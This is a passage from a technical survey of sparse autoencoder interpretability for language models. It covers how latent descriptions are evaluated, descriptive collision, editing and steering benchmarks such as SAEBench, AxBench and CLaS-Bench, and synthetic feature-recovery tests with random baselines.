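Using equal numbers of active and inactive passages also makes descriptions look more precise than they are. Suppose a scorer using a description correctly classifies 90% of both active and inactive passages. If the latent is active in one passage in 1,000, then 100,000 ordinary passages include 100 active ones, of which the scorer finds 90. It also accepts 9,990 inactive ones, so fewer than 1% of the passages it picks activate the latent.

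In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) make the test harder by choosing inactive sentences that resemble the active ones. These hard negatives rule out broad descriptions that would pass a test using random sentences, and they exposed biases in existing methods. Lamsiyah and colleagues count success on ordinary unseen passages as moderate evidence for a description. For stronger evidence, they also want hard negatives and a test of whether the description distinguishes the latent from similar ones.

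### One description for many latents

An accurate description of a latent can still fail to distinguish it from others. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) examined this problem in 722 latents from Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-70M that researchers had labeled by hand. The latents had only 235 different labels, and 82.1% of them shared a label with at least one other latent. Researchers had labeled 101 of them "plural nouns".

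McCann also measures how much a label reveals about which latent it describes. Identifying one latent out of 722 takes log₂ 722 = 9.50 bits. If n latents share a label, someone who reads it still needs log₂ n bits to identify the latent. On average they need 2.85 bits, equivalent to a choice among about seven latents.

These figures probably overstate how often latents share a description in a typical dictionary. The 15 most common labels all concern singular and plural forms or the pronouns "he" and "she", so the researchers had labelled many latents from one small area of grammar. The latents for plural nouns also come from two models, many layers and several kinds of component. Some may represent the same feature at different places in a network, and those should share a label. McCann expects machine-written labels to be repeated more often but has not measured this.

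Detection can't reveal the problem because it tests each latent separately. If two latents have the same description and are active on the same test passages, they must get the same score. McCann proposes a discrimination score to test them against each other:

1. For latent f, find other latents that are active on many of the same texts.
2. For each such latent g, choose one text that activates f but not g, and another that activates g but not f.
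3. Give a judge the description of f and ask how likely each text is to activate it.
4. Count how often the judge gives the higher probability to the text that activates f.

Suppose f responds to plural nouns in algebra and g to plural nouns in other scientific writing. The judge can only guess if the description is "plural nouns", so the score is about 50%. The score should be much higher if the description is "plural nouns in algebra". McCann has not yet run the test and estimates that it would cost about 32 times as much as detection.

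A simpler proposal divides a description's detection score by the number of latents that share it. A score of 0.95 for "plural nouns" would fall to less than 0.01. But rewording the description as "nouns in the plural" would avoid the penalty without adding any information.

### Testing and revising descriptions

A description also predicts how the latent will respond to texts that nobody has written yet. Bills and colleagues had already asked GPT-4 to think of possible counterexamples to a description, measured the neuron's activation on them, and revised the description. The revised descriptions scored higher. Ma and colleagues refine descriptions step by step with a tree-based method, and use a format that allows a description to have several components.

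*SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives the whole process to a group of language model agents. The agents start with the ten passages that activate a latent most strongly and propose four explanations. For each explanation, they write a text that should activate the latent, run it through the network, and measure the result. They then accept the explanation, reject it, revise it or try another text. They can accept several explanations if the latent has several meanings.

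The public site Neuronpedia described one latent in Qwen3-4B as "English negative contractions using 'n't'". The agents found that neither "won't" nor "don't" activated the latent, and concluded that it responds mainly to "can't".

Han and colleagues compared the two sets of descriptions on ten random latents from each of four layers in each of three models. They measured how often new texts written from a description activated the latent, and how well the description predicted activations on existing texts. Averaged over the 12 layers, SAGE raised the success rate for new texts from 0.30 to 0.59, but prediction accuracy only from 0.64 to 0.71. The larger gain was partly to be expected, because the agents had revised their descriptions using the same kind of test.

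Counterexamples can also overturn claims about what a latent represents. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) examines latents that seem to represent reasoning. The researchers used a language model to help find texts without reasoning that activated such latents. They also found paraphrases of reasoning texts that kept the meaning but suppressed the activation. These latents probably respond to wording that often accompanies reasoning. A list of the texts that activate them most strongly would not reveal this.

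*SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) generates descriptions without collecting any passages. It inserts a latent's atom into a language model's activations and trains the later layers to describe the latent. The trained system can describe latents it has not seen, including those from other dictionaries and, with a small adapter, those from other language models. Working without passages removes the bias that comes from choosing them, but the descriptions still need testing against real activations.

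### Describing effects instead of causes

Some latents are easier to describe by what they make the model write than by which texts activate them. Paulo and colleagues found one in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words connected with reputation. The texts that activate it have no simple description, and its detection score is only 0.60. For such cases, Gur-Arieh and colleagues proposed output-centred descriptions in 2025, which predict how a latent affects the model's output.

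Paulo and colleagues' test for such a description, called intervention scoring, changes the latent while the model writes. A scorer model reads the result, and the score is

average of log p(description | changed text) − average of log p(description | ordinary text).

If the changed text raises the probability of the description from 1% to 4%, the score is log 4, or about 1.4. A very strong change could make the model repeat a single word, which would be easy to describe, so the test compares latents only at the same strength, measured by how far the change shifts the model's next-token probabilities.

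Latents with low fuzzing scores had slightly higher intervention scores on average, though the relationship was weak. Some latents that seem uninterpretable from their inputs may therefore have clear effects.

### Intruder tests with a language model as judge

All these scores work only if a latent's meaning can be put into a few words. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) argue that a latent can be interpretable without such a description, as long as a person who has seen some examples can tell which other texts will activate it. They therefore removed the description and returned to the intruder test, using passages instead of words.

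The judge sees five passages of 32 tokens and has to pick the intruder. Four of the passages activate the latent at a similar strength. The fifth, the intruder, activates other latents but not this one. The active tokens are marked in the first four, and the same number of random tokens are marked in the intruder. Random guessing is correct 20% of the time.

Paulo and Belrose took the test themselves on 56 latents from SmolLM2, a model with 135 million parameters. They found the intruder 65% of the time overall and 78% of the time for the strongest activations. A third of the latents scored above 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%.

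Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores on the same latents had a correlation of 0.84 with the human scores. Claude usually rated a latent as slightly harder to read than the humans did. Llama 3.1 8B had an accuracy of only 27%, so the method needs a capable model. On a smaller set of 40 latents, the two human judges' scores had a correlation of 0.87 with each other, and Claude's scores had correlations of 0.86 and 0.69 with theirs.

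Human intruder scores correlated at only 0.69 with fuzzing and 0.50 with detection. The language model judge has an advantage partly because it does the same task as the humans. Still, a good detection score is only a rough guide to whether a person will see the pattern in a latent's texts.

Paulo and Belrose also used the test to check whether strong and weak activations of a latent look alike. All five passages now activated the latent, but one came from a different part of its activation range. Llama 3.1 70B picked out a weak activation from among the strongest ones 51% of the time, compared with 20% expected by chance. The texts that activate a latent most strongly are therefore often not typical of the others that activate it.

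A latent with mixed meanings can still score well on the intruder test. Suppose a latent has two clear, equally common meanings. All four active passages will share a meaning one time in eight, and they will split two and two three times in eight. In both cases the intruder is easy to find because it is the only passage without a partner. The other half of the time they split three to one, and the judge has to guess between the intruder and the single passage with the other meaning. Overall accuracy is 75%, which is higher than the human average for all latents.

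### Contrastive stories and labelled concepts

Another way to avoid descriptions is to use texts whose differences are already known. *CE-Bench* (2025) does this with 5,000 pairs of short stories about 1,000 subjects. Its developers chose the subjects from Wikidata, a public database. They used rules to narrow more than 117 million entries to about 16,000 familiar ones, then picked 1,000 at random and checked them by hand. GPT-4.1 wrote five pairs of stories about each subject, and the two stories in each pair contrast in meaning.

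If two stories have the same subject, a latent for that subject should be about equally active in both, while a latent for the property that differs between them should be much more active in one. But the developers' rules excluded obscure, abstract and ambiguous subjects, so the benchmark tests latents for familiar things better than latents for grammar or abstract ideas.

*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2026) uses five datasets of words and sentences with known concepts to measure how much a latent's range of activations differs between concepts. By this measure, autoencoder latents separated concepts better than the neurons of Gemma-2-2B and DeepSeek-R1 did. A latent could still have a second meaning that the datasets don't cover.

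### Atomic interpretable units

Zhang and Wang argue that researchers have been collecting scores without first deciding what a dictionary is for. They say it should provide atomic interpretable units, the basic parts people can use to explain a model's behaviour. Ideally, latents and concepts would match one to one, which leads to four requirements: every concept has a latent, no two latents represent the same concept, no latent mixes concepts, and no latent is dead. They add that only a few latents should be active on each input, because nobody can use an explanation with 1,000 terms.

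DAME (Dominance-Aware Monosemanticity Evaluation) is a ranking task that tests latents for mixed concepts. For each latent, it divides texts into groups with low, medium and high activation. A language model reads the latent's description and one text from each group, then ranks the three texts by how strongly they should activate the latent. Only a fully correct order counts, so random guessing succeeds about 17% of the time.

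The groups depend on each latent's own range, which avoids a fault in the simulation method of Bills and colleagues. That method divides the range up to the maximum into equal steps, so if one text has an activation of 100 and all the others lie between 1 and 9, ten steps would put all the others in the lowest group.

Zhang and Wang tested DAME on 80 artificial latents. For each latent, they compared the correct description with one that swapped the conditions for medium and high activation. DAME scored the correct description higher for all 80 latents. Predicting activations in equal steps did so for 67, and yes-or-no tests did so for at most 22. The yes-or-no tests did badly because both descriptions give the same conditions for whether a latent is active.

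Zhang and Wang used DAME and found that dominant latents, those with the largest share of the total activation, are less interpretable than the rest. Across several hundred autoencoders, the language model ranked all three texts correctly 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of latents and 64.1% for the others.

This gap is small, and about a third of the autoencoders did not show it. It was largest for BatchTopK, at 5.9 percentage points, and not significant for Gated or JumpReLU autoencoders. A lower score could also mean that the description was poor rather than that the latent had several meanings. However, Zhang and Wang found a similar pattern in 210 autoencoders trained on artificial data with known concepts, where they needed neither descriptions nor a language model judge. The evidence that dominant latents mix more meanings is therefore fairly consistent.

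Zhang and Wang counted two latents as redundant if their atoms had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In the median autoencoder, latents in the most dominant quarter had 1.64 times as many redundant partners as the average active latent.

Some of these duplicates are hard to notice because they are active on different texts. In one dictionary for Pythia-160M, one latent responds to "the" and another to possessives such as "whose". In a sample, they were active 316 and 57 times, but only seven times together. Yet their atoms have a cosine similarity of 0.74, and adding either atom to the model's activations raised the score for the next word "aim" by a similar amount. Descriptions based on the texts that activate these latents would make them look unrelated, although they have much the same effect on the model's output.

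## Testing sparse codes by prediction and intervention

A description can predict a latent's activity perfectly even if the latent is useless in practice and the language model doesn't use it. Researchers test usefulness by comparing latents with simpler methods on tasks with known answers. They test whether the model uses a latent by changing the latent and measuring how the model's output changes.

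### Four kinds of claim

Lamsiyah and colleagues separate claims about recovery, meaning, faithfulness and usefulness, which need different evidence. The table applies these claims to a latent labelled "positive sentiment".

| Claim | What it says about the latent | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery | Its atom is one of the directions that generated the activations | A match with a known dictionary, which only artificial data provide |
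| Meaning | It is active on approving texts and not on similar texts without approval | Correct predictions on unseen texts, including near misses |
| Faithfulness | The model uses it when it processes sentiment | Edits that change the output as predicted, plus tests of other routes to the same output |
| Usefulness | It helps someone to classify or change text | A better result than the best alternative given the same information |

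A classifier can predict well from this latent even if the model's later layers don't use its direction, so classification accuracy is not evidence of faithfulness. A failed edit isn't conclusive either. If the model represents sentiment in two places, removing it from one may not change the output, even though the model normally uses both.

A latent's usefulness also depends on the task. Kim and colleagues improved multilingual search by removing latents that were active in almost every text in a language. Someone who wants a chatbot to answer in Spanish would instead need to strengthen the latents for Spanish.

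### Editing a latent without losing the rest

The simplest edit changes an activation's code from a to a′ and decodes it, which also removes whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. The error-preserving edit described earlier adds that error, e = x − (Da + b), back:

x′ = Da′ + b + e = x + D(a′ − a).

Suppose the activation is (2.0, 1.1) and its reconstruction is (1.8, 0.8), so the error is (0.2, 0.3). A researcher switches off a latent with the atom (0.8, 0.6) and a weight of 1. The simple edit gives (1.0, 0.2), while the error-preserving edit gives (1.2, 0.5), which differs from the original activation only by the atom. If the researcher changes nothing, the error-preserving formula returns the original activation, but the simple one returns (1.8, 0.8), which could already change the model's output.

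Even if the reconstruction error is kept, the edited activation may be one the model would never produce on its own. Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore suggest further controls, such as random changes of the same size, replacement values that occur naturally, and tests of unrelated abilities.

Even a well-controlled edit can succeed through a mechanism the model does not normally use. Makelov and colleagues described this problem in 2024, and Lamsiyah and colleagues illustrate it with a three-coordinate model whose output is the sum of the last two coordinates. Input A has the activation (2, 0, 1) and input B has (0, 0, 0), so the outputs are 1 and 0. The first coordinate differs between the inputs but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is zero for both inputs, so the third causes the whole difference in output.

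Replacing B's position along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 with A's changes B to (1, 1, 0) and raises its output to 1, the same as for A. The third coordinate is still zero. The output rises because the edit takes a signal from a coordinate that doesn't affect the output and writes it to one that does, but that the model wasn't using. This result could be mistaken for evidence that the direction carries the information. Copying A's coordinates into B one at a time shows that the third coordinate carries it, because only that copy changes the output.

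Such directions may not be common in trained autoencoders, but because they are possible, a successful edit proves only that the edit has an effect. A claim about the unedited model also needs evidence that the same pathway is active without intervention.

### What SAEBench measures

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) applies eight metrics to more than 200 autoencoders of seven designs, trained on middle layers of Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M. Three of the metrics are versions of tests described earlier: loss recovered, the detection test for written descriptions, and the first-letter test for absorption. The others are sparse probing, RAVEL, spurious correlation removal, targeted probe perturbation and unlearning.

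Sparse probing uses 35 yes-or-no tasks with known answers, such as identifying a person's profession, a document's language or the sentiment of a product review. The test encodes each text, averages each latent over the tokens, and picks the k latents whose averages differ most between positive and negative examples. It then trains a logistic regression on those latents and measures its accuracy on new texts. High accuracy with k = 1 means a single latent is enough to identify the property.

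All the autoencoders beat single coordinates of the residual stream, which scored 0.65 on Gemma-2-2B. This is a weak baseline, since there is no reason to expect those coordinates to mean anything. The autoencoders' scores fell in a narrow range, so they are weak evidence of which design is best.

RAVEL, which Huang and colleagues introduced in 2024, tests whether an edit can change one fact about a city or a Nobel laureate without changing others:

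1. Encode the model's activations for "Paris" and "Tokyo".
2. Copy a chosen set of latent values from Tokyo's code into Paris's code.
3. Decode the result, put it back into the model, and let the model complete statements about Paris.

If the chosen latents represent only the country, the model should now place Paris in Japan but still complete "People in Paris speak" with French. The cause score measures how often the intended fact changes, and the isolation score measures how often the other facts stay the same. The final score is the average of the two. The latents to copy are selected by a training procedure that aims both to change the intended fact and to preserve the others.

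A high RAVEL score means different attributes have separate latents. A score near 0.5 is little evidence of this, because copying nothing would also score 0.5, with perfect isolation but no change in the intended fact. For comparison, a supervised method that learned its own directions for the attributes scored 0.87.

Spurious correlation removal starts with a probe that has learned the wrong lesson. In one version, the training texts are biographies of male professors and female nurses, so the probe learns to use gender as well as profession. The test finds the latents that contribute most to a separate probe for gender, sets them to zero, and measures how well the original probe then identifies professions in a balanced set. The score is

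(A_edited − A_biased) / (A_ideal − A_biased),

where A_biased and A_edited are the probe's accuracy before and after the edit, and A_ideal is the accuracy of a probe trained directly on profession. If the edit raises accuracy from 65% to 80% and the ideal probe gets 95%, the score is 0.5. A high score means that a few latents, 20 in the main results, contain most of the information about gender and little about profession.

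Targeted probe perturbation extends this idea to several classes. It trains one probe for each class, such as attorney or dentist, and finds the latents most relevant to each. It then sets one class's latents to zero and measures the effect on every probe. The score is the average fall in accuracy for the matching probe minus the average fall for the others. If switching off each class's latents costs its own probe 30 percentage points and the other probes 2, the score is 0.28. (The published formula has the opposite sign, which would give good autoencoders negative scores.)

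Both probe tests set latents to zero because this is stricter than raising them. Raising one latent for gender can change an output even if 50 others also represent gender, but removing gender requires finding all of them. However, the tests measure effects on a probe, not on the language model, so they can show that a concept is confined to a few latents but not that the model uses those latents.

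The unlearning metric tests the model itself. It selects latents that are often active on texts about dangerous biology but rarely on Wikipedia, and sets them to negative values whenever they activate. The score depends on how far accuracy falls on questions about dangerous biology while accuracy on unrelated subjects stays above 99%. It counts only questions that the model could answer before the edit.

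Better reconstruction did not reliably lead to better scores on the other metrics. For Gemma-2-2B, Matryoshka autoencoders reconstructed activations slightly less well than TopK and BatchTopK at an L0 of 40 to 200, but did best on absorption, sparse probing, RAVEL and both tests that remove latents. Their advantage on spurious correlation removal did not appear in Pythia-160M. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the smaller model represents concepts such as professions less robustly.

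Increasing the dictionary from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents improved reconstruction and description scores, but for most designs it worsened absorption and spurious correlation removal. This may be because larger dictionaries split broad concepts into narrower latents, so switching off 20 of them may leave much of a concept in place. No single L0 was best on every test. Sparser codes often had clearer latents, but results on RAVEL and targeted probe perturbation were better with an L0 above 400.

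Karvonen and colleagues say that simple baselines beat autoencoders on several of the tasks. They kept those tasks so that the benchmark would cover diverse criteria. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) examines whether such benchmarks are dependable, as does the next section.

### Probes on latents and on dense activations

If latents correspond to concepts, a probe trained on them should need fewer examples and be less easily misled by wrong labels than one trained on the original activations. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this on 113 binary classification datasets, mainly with Gemma 2 9B. They encoded the activation at each text's last token, chose the 16 or 128 latents that differed most between the two classes, and trained a logistic regression on them. The baselines were five standard classifiers trained on the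 original activations.

With many classifiers and datasets, some autoencoder probes will win by chance. To avoid counting such wins, Kantamneni and colleagues selected the method that did best on each dataset's validation data, as a practitioner would, and recorded its AUC on separate test data. They did this once with only the baselines available and once with the autoencoder probes added. AUC is the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one.

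With plenty of balanced data, the procedure chose an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average test performance fell slightly. Adding an option can lower the average because the procedure may choose a method that did well on the validation data by luck. Adding autoencoder probes also brought no meaningful average gain when there were as few as two training examples or when one class made up only 5% of the data.

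The researchers tested the effect of wrong labels by comparing one autoencoder probe directly with logistic regression, because corrupted validation data would make the selection procedure unreliable. The autoencoder probe did no better on average. It often did worse when the test texts differed from the training texts. One latent identified mentions of a living room in English with an AUC of 0.99, but this fell to 0.64 when the texts were in French. The latent was not active on the French phrase. Its label, "mentions of living rooms", did not indicate that it worked only in some languages.

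An earlier Anthropic study had found a small advantage for autoencoder probes. It used each latent's maximum over all the tokens in a text, and a baseline that took the maximum of each dense coordinate in the same way. Kantamneni and colleagues point out that this is a poor way to combine dense activations, because their single coordinates have no special meaning. They built a stronger baseline,

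score = Σₜ wₜ (xₜ · v), with wₜ = exp(xₜ · q) / Σₛ exp(xₛ · q),

where xₜ is the activation at token t. The vector q learns which tokens matter, and v learns what to look for there.

Autoencoder probes won on 19.6% of datasets when they could use every token and the baselines could use only the last one. This fell to 8.7% when a baseline that could also use every token was added. More than half of the apparent advantage therefore came from using more tokens, which doesn't require an autoencoder.

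The study did find one case where a latent was clearly better. In CoLA, a collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical, a latent for ungrammatical text did not match some of the labels. A majority vote of three language models suggested that about a quarter of the labels were wrong. Logistic regression could also find mislabelled sentences, but the single latent was much more accurate on them, probably because the autoencoder had learned it without the faulty labels, whereas the regression had been trained on them.

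Google DeepMind's interpretability team also reported negative results on practical tasks in 2025.

### Steering with AxBench

Steering means changing activations while a model writes, so that its output includes a chosen concept. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared steering methods on Gemma 2 using 500 concepts at each of four sites, two layers in each of two models. A simple alternative to an autoencoder is the difference in means,

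w = average activation with the concept − average activation without it.

A researcher adds a multiple of w to an activation to steer towards the concept, or takes the dot product of w and an activation to detect it. Computing w requires labelled examples, and AxBench used language models to write 144 for each concept.

In the steering test, the model answers ordinary instructions during the intervention. A language model rates each answer from 0 to 2 for how well it includes the concept, how well it follows the instruction, and how fluent it is. The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so ratings of 2, 1 and 1 give 1.2, and a 0 on any of them gives 0. An answer that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge in every sentence therefore scores badly if it no longer addresses the question.

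Prompting was the best method for steering, followed by fine-tuning. The difference in means was among the best methods for detecting concepts. Autoencoders were not competitive on either task.

The concepts in AxBench came from existing descriptions of autoencoder latents. If a description was wrong, the test steered with a latent that did not represent the described concept, whereas the difference in means was computed from examples of that concept. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, addressed this by using data to label the latents. They ran Gemma 2 9B on posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums and looked for latents whose activity predicted a tag that users had given the posts, such as "baseball". They removed latents without a measurable effect on the output, kept the 50 best matches, and tuned the steering strength for each one.

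On several forums, the selected latents scored below prompting but about as well as LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains small additions to the model's weights, had scored in AxBench. However, the LoRA score came from the original AxBench concepts, and forum tags may be easier, since prompting also did better with them. The ratings for including the concept are more convincing evidence, because the gap between latents and prompting mostly closed there. Many of the original failures therefore probably came from labelling or selection, not from the latents themselves. But choosing latents with labelled data gives up part of the appeal of autoencoders, which learn their atoms without labels.

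### The gap in CLaS-Bench

*CLaS-Bench* (Gurgurov, Al Ghussin and colleagues, 2026) tests whether steering can make a model answer in a chosen language. The researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B a set of 70 questions in each of 32 languages and steered it towards each language in turn. The score is the harmonic mean of the share of answers in the right language and their average relevance. If 90% of answers are in the right language and average relevance is 50%, the score is 64.

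| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Difference in means, activations | 84.5 |
| Neurons specific to a language | 80.1 |
| Instruction in English | 67.7 |
| Instruction in the target language | 67.3 |
| Direction from a linear probe | 48.6 |
| Difference in means, sparse codes | 42.3 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 23.6 |
| Principal component analysis | 15.1 |

The autoencoder version computes the difference between the average codes for two languages, adds a multiple of it to the current code, and decodes the result with the reconstruction error added back. A little algebra shows how this differs from the ordinary difference in means. Since each activation equals Da + b + e,

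difference in average activations = D × (difference in average codes) + difference in average errors.

The directions that the two methods add to the activations differ only by what the dictionary misses about the languages. They would be the same if the errors had the same average in both languages. Gurgurov and colleagues suggest reconstruction error and gaps in the autoencoder's training data as causes. Adding the error back preserves the activation being edited, but it doesn't restore the missing language information to the steering direction. Gaps in the training data would also fit the uneven results, since the autoencoder version scored 12 points lower than the ordinary one for Chinese but 86 points lower for Vietnamese.

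The settings could explain the rest of the gap. Autoencoders were available for only five layers, while the ordinary method could use any layer. The strengths aren't comparable either. The ordinary method scales its direction to a fixed length in the activations, whereas the autoencoder version fixes the length of the change in the code. A code change of (0.6, 0.8) has length 1, but with unit-length atoms the decoded change can have any length from 0.2 to 1.4, depending on the angle between the two atoms. The paper's text gives a strength of 15 for the best autoencoder setting, but the survey by Lamsiyah and colleagues gives 5. The experiment shows that the ordinary method works better as a whole, but not how much of the 42-point gap comes from using sparse codes.

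### Whether readable latents steer better

Many researchers choose latents for steering because their descriptions are clear. In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether more readable dictionaries also steer better. They trained 90 autoencoders on three models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity. They scored each dictionary's readability with SAEBench's detection test and used AxBench's method to score steering with 100 of its latents.

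They then compared every pair of dictionaries with Kendall's τ, which, leaving ties aside, is

(pairs in the same order on both scores − pairs in opposite orders) / all pairs.

The result was 0.298, so the more readable dictionary also steered better in about 65% of pairs. Part of this agreement may come from the descriptions, because both tests depend on them. A poor description makes a latent's activity harder to predict and also sets the wrong target for steering.

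The relationship was strongest for the sparsest codes, with a τ of 0.54 at an L0 of about 50. τ was 0.18 at an L0 of 160 and −0.22 at 520, but neither differs reliably from zero. Among the five designs, only Gated autoencoders had a negative τ (−0.20), and it was also not significant.

Wang and colleagues next looked for the latents that steer best. They amplified each latent and measured the change in −log p, where p is the probability of the model's most likely next token. Selecting latents with large changes, in either direction, raised the average steering score from 0.13 to 0.33 for Gemma 2 2B and from 0.17 to 0.40 for Qwen 2.5 3B. Both improved scores are still low on a scale that goes up to 2. They tried several subsets for each dictionary and kept the best, which may have inflated the gains.

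After this selection, τ fell to 0.08, which is not distinguishable from zero. Wang and colleagues conclude that readability is at best irrelevant for the latents that steer most effectively, but they still measured readability across the whole dictionary rather than for the selected latents. Their test therefore shows only that a dictionary's average readability doesn't predict how well its best steering latents will work.

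Jørgensen and Hansen studied individual latents and found a closer connection between description and steering. The latents that best matched a forum tag usually steered towards that tag, and the filter for effects on the output helped only modestly. High sparsity also made little difference in their experiment. How closely a latent matches labelled data may therefore predict steering better than a dictionary's average description score.

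### Positive results and the case for discovery

Kantamneni and colleagues cite several studies that found practical advantages for sparse codes. In one, Marks and colleagues used latents to find and remove bias in classifiers. In another, switching off latents worked better than the alternatives at stopping a model from writing regular expressions, a notation for text patterns, when labelled data were scarce. Kantamneni and colleagues note that each study examined a single example in detail and that the baselines varied in quality. They also cite two negative results. In one, GPT-2 latents separated facts about places less well than neurons did, and in the other, autoencoders were worse than baselines at removing knowledge about bioweapons.

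Fereidouni and colleagues found that partly suppressing latents gave more precise control over concepts than partly suppressing the model's own neurons. Their best method bases the amount of suppression on the range of activations typical of each concept. It removed concepts effectively while raising perplexity less than the other methods they tried. The comparison with neurons is fair, but it doesn't show that latents would outperform a direction learned from labelled examples.

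In 2025, Peng and colleagues replied to the negative results by arguing that autoencoders are for discovering unknown concepts. A probe or a difference in means requires someone to choose a concept and collect examples of it first, whereas an autoencoder's dictionary contains thousands of candidate concepts before anyone has chosen one. On this view, most of the benchmarks above start from a known concept and therefore test autoencoders on the wrong task.

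The success of HypotheSAEs, the earlier method for finding properties of texts that predict an outcome, supports this reply. The CoLA case is also consistent with it, since the researchers first noticed the faulty labels through a latent and only later found that logistic regression could also reveal them. Lamsiyah and colleagues similarly recommend using a well-tuned probe to predict a known property and including directions taken directly from the activations when trying to control output. They suggest considering an autoencoder when a reusable set of features would help to explore many questions.

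Latents also need to meet a lower standard when researchers use them for discovery. If a latent suggests that surprising headlines attract more clicks, researchers can test this on new headlines whether or not the language model uses the latent. But if the discovery is about the model itself, such as a hidden reason for its answers, they still need evidence that the latent is part of the pathway the model normally uses.

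## Random baselines, known answers and checks on the benchmarks

A benchmark can show that one dictionary is better than another only if worse dictionaries reliably score lower. Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so researchers test benchmarks indirectly. They train autoencoders on artificial data whose features they chose, compare trained systems with partly random ones, and rerun the benchmark to see how much the score changes.

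### Recovering features from artificial data

Korznikov and colleagues drew 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions. Each artificial activation is a weighted sum of about 20 of them,

x = Σ bᵢcᵢfᵢ,

where fᵢ is the direction of feature i, bᵢ is 1 if the feature is active and 0 otherwise, and cᵢ is its strength. They gave every autoencoder 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, so both settings matched the data exactly. To measure recovery, they took the highest cosine between each true feature and any atom.

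In one version of the data, each feature was active on one in 160 inputs. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka autoencoders reached an explained variance of about 0.67 but found almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, only three of the 3,200 features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any atom. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features.

In a more realistic version, the most common features were active on about one input in 16 and the rarest on about one in 316,000. All four designs explained 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, and the other three recovered only 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

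With these frequencies, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all activity. A dictionary that learns only those features reconstructs roughly half of the variation, and its other atoms can be blends of features that fit some of the rest.

Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK does better because its strict limit on active latents leaves less room for alternative solutions. But they had set this limit, k, to the right number, which nobody knows for a language model. Lamsiyah and colleagues report that, in the study that introduced group bias adaptation, TopK recovered 98.4% of 128 artificial features at k = 20 but only 23.4% at k = 50.

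The task is also close to the limit of what is possible. By the compressed-sensing rule given earlier, finding 20 active features among 3,200 takes on the order of 20 × ln(3,200/20), or about 101, dimensions, and these data have 100. TopK's near-perfect result with equal frequencies shows that an autoencoder can still learn the directions.

### SynthSAEBench

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a larger test with more of the structure expected in language. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with an average of 34 active at a time. By the same rule, these features need on the order of 210 dimensions, so the 768 available leave a wider margin than in the data of Korznikov and colleagues.

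The features include 10,880 that form 128 trees. A feature in a tree can be active only when its parent is active. For example, a feature for Labradors would need the feature for dogs to be active too. Two children of the same parent are never active together. Some features also tend to be active together for other reasons, and a few are active far more often than the rest. The recommended dictionary has only 4,096 latents, because dictionaries for language models probably also have fewer latents than the model has features.

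The benchmark has two main scores. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs atoms with true features one to one and averages their cosine similarities, so it measures the quality of the dictionary. F1 measures how well each latent detects the feature its atom matches best, so it also depends on the quality of the encoder.

Matryoshka autoencoders did best on both scores, with F1 peaking at about 0.88, although their reconstruction was poor. Logistic regressions trained with the correct labels reached 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent features, so a linear method could read these features from the activations. Raising L0 made the latents miss fewer occurrences of their features but produced more false alarms.

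Autoencoders that choose latents by matching pursuit had the best reconstruction but low F1 and MCC. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso put the same number of features into fewer dimensions, so that their directions overlapped more, these autoencoders explained more variance but recovered the features less well. The search reduced the error by using accidental overlaps between features. A more powerful encoder can therefore narrow the amortisation gap without finding better features.

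SAEBench shows the same contrast for Matryoshka autoencoders on language models, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso take such agreement as evidence that results on their data carry over to real models. But when Korznikov and colleagues trained their own autoencoders on SynthSAEBench, TopK came first of four designs and Matryoshka came last. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had not included TopK. The average best cosine for Matryoshka was 0.309 at k = 20 and 0.375 at k = 100, against 0.644 and 0.825 for TopK. The two teams used different settings and measures of recovery. A ranking of designs can therefore depend on how researchers set up the comparison, even when the features are known.

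### Autoencoders with random parts

For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues made three baselines that stop part of the autoencoder from learning:

- **Frozen decoder:** The atoms keep their random starting directions, and only the encoder and biases learn.
- **Frozen encoder:** The encoder's directions stay random, and training adjusts only the activation thresholds and the decoder.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** The atoms can move, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. The encoder learns freely.

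They trained these alongside ordinary autoencoders on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, with 73,728 latents each. The table gives averages over three training runs for BatchTopK at an L0 of 160.

| Version | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing (RAVEL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
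| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

Korznikov and colleagues summarise their results by comparing baselines with full training, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for written explanations, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. The baseline scores don't all come from the same baseline. The 0.69 for probing comes from the frozen decoder and the 0.73 for editing from the soft-frozen decoder. The 0.87 for explanations also seems to come from the soft-frozen decoder, although the main text gives 0.88. No baseline matches full training on every test. The soft-frozen decoder is clearly worse at probing, and the frozen decoder at editing.

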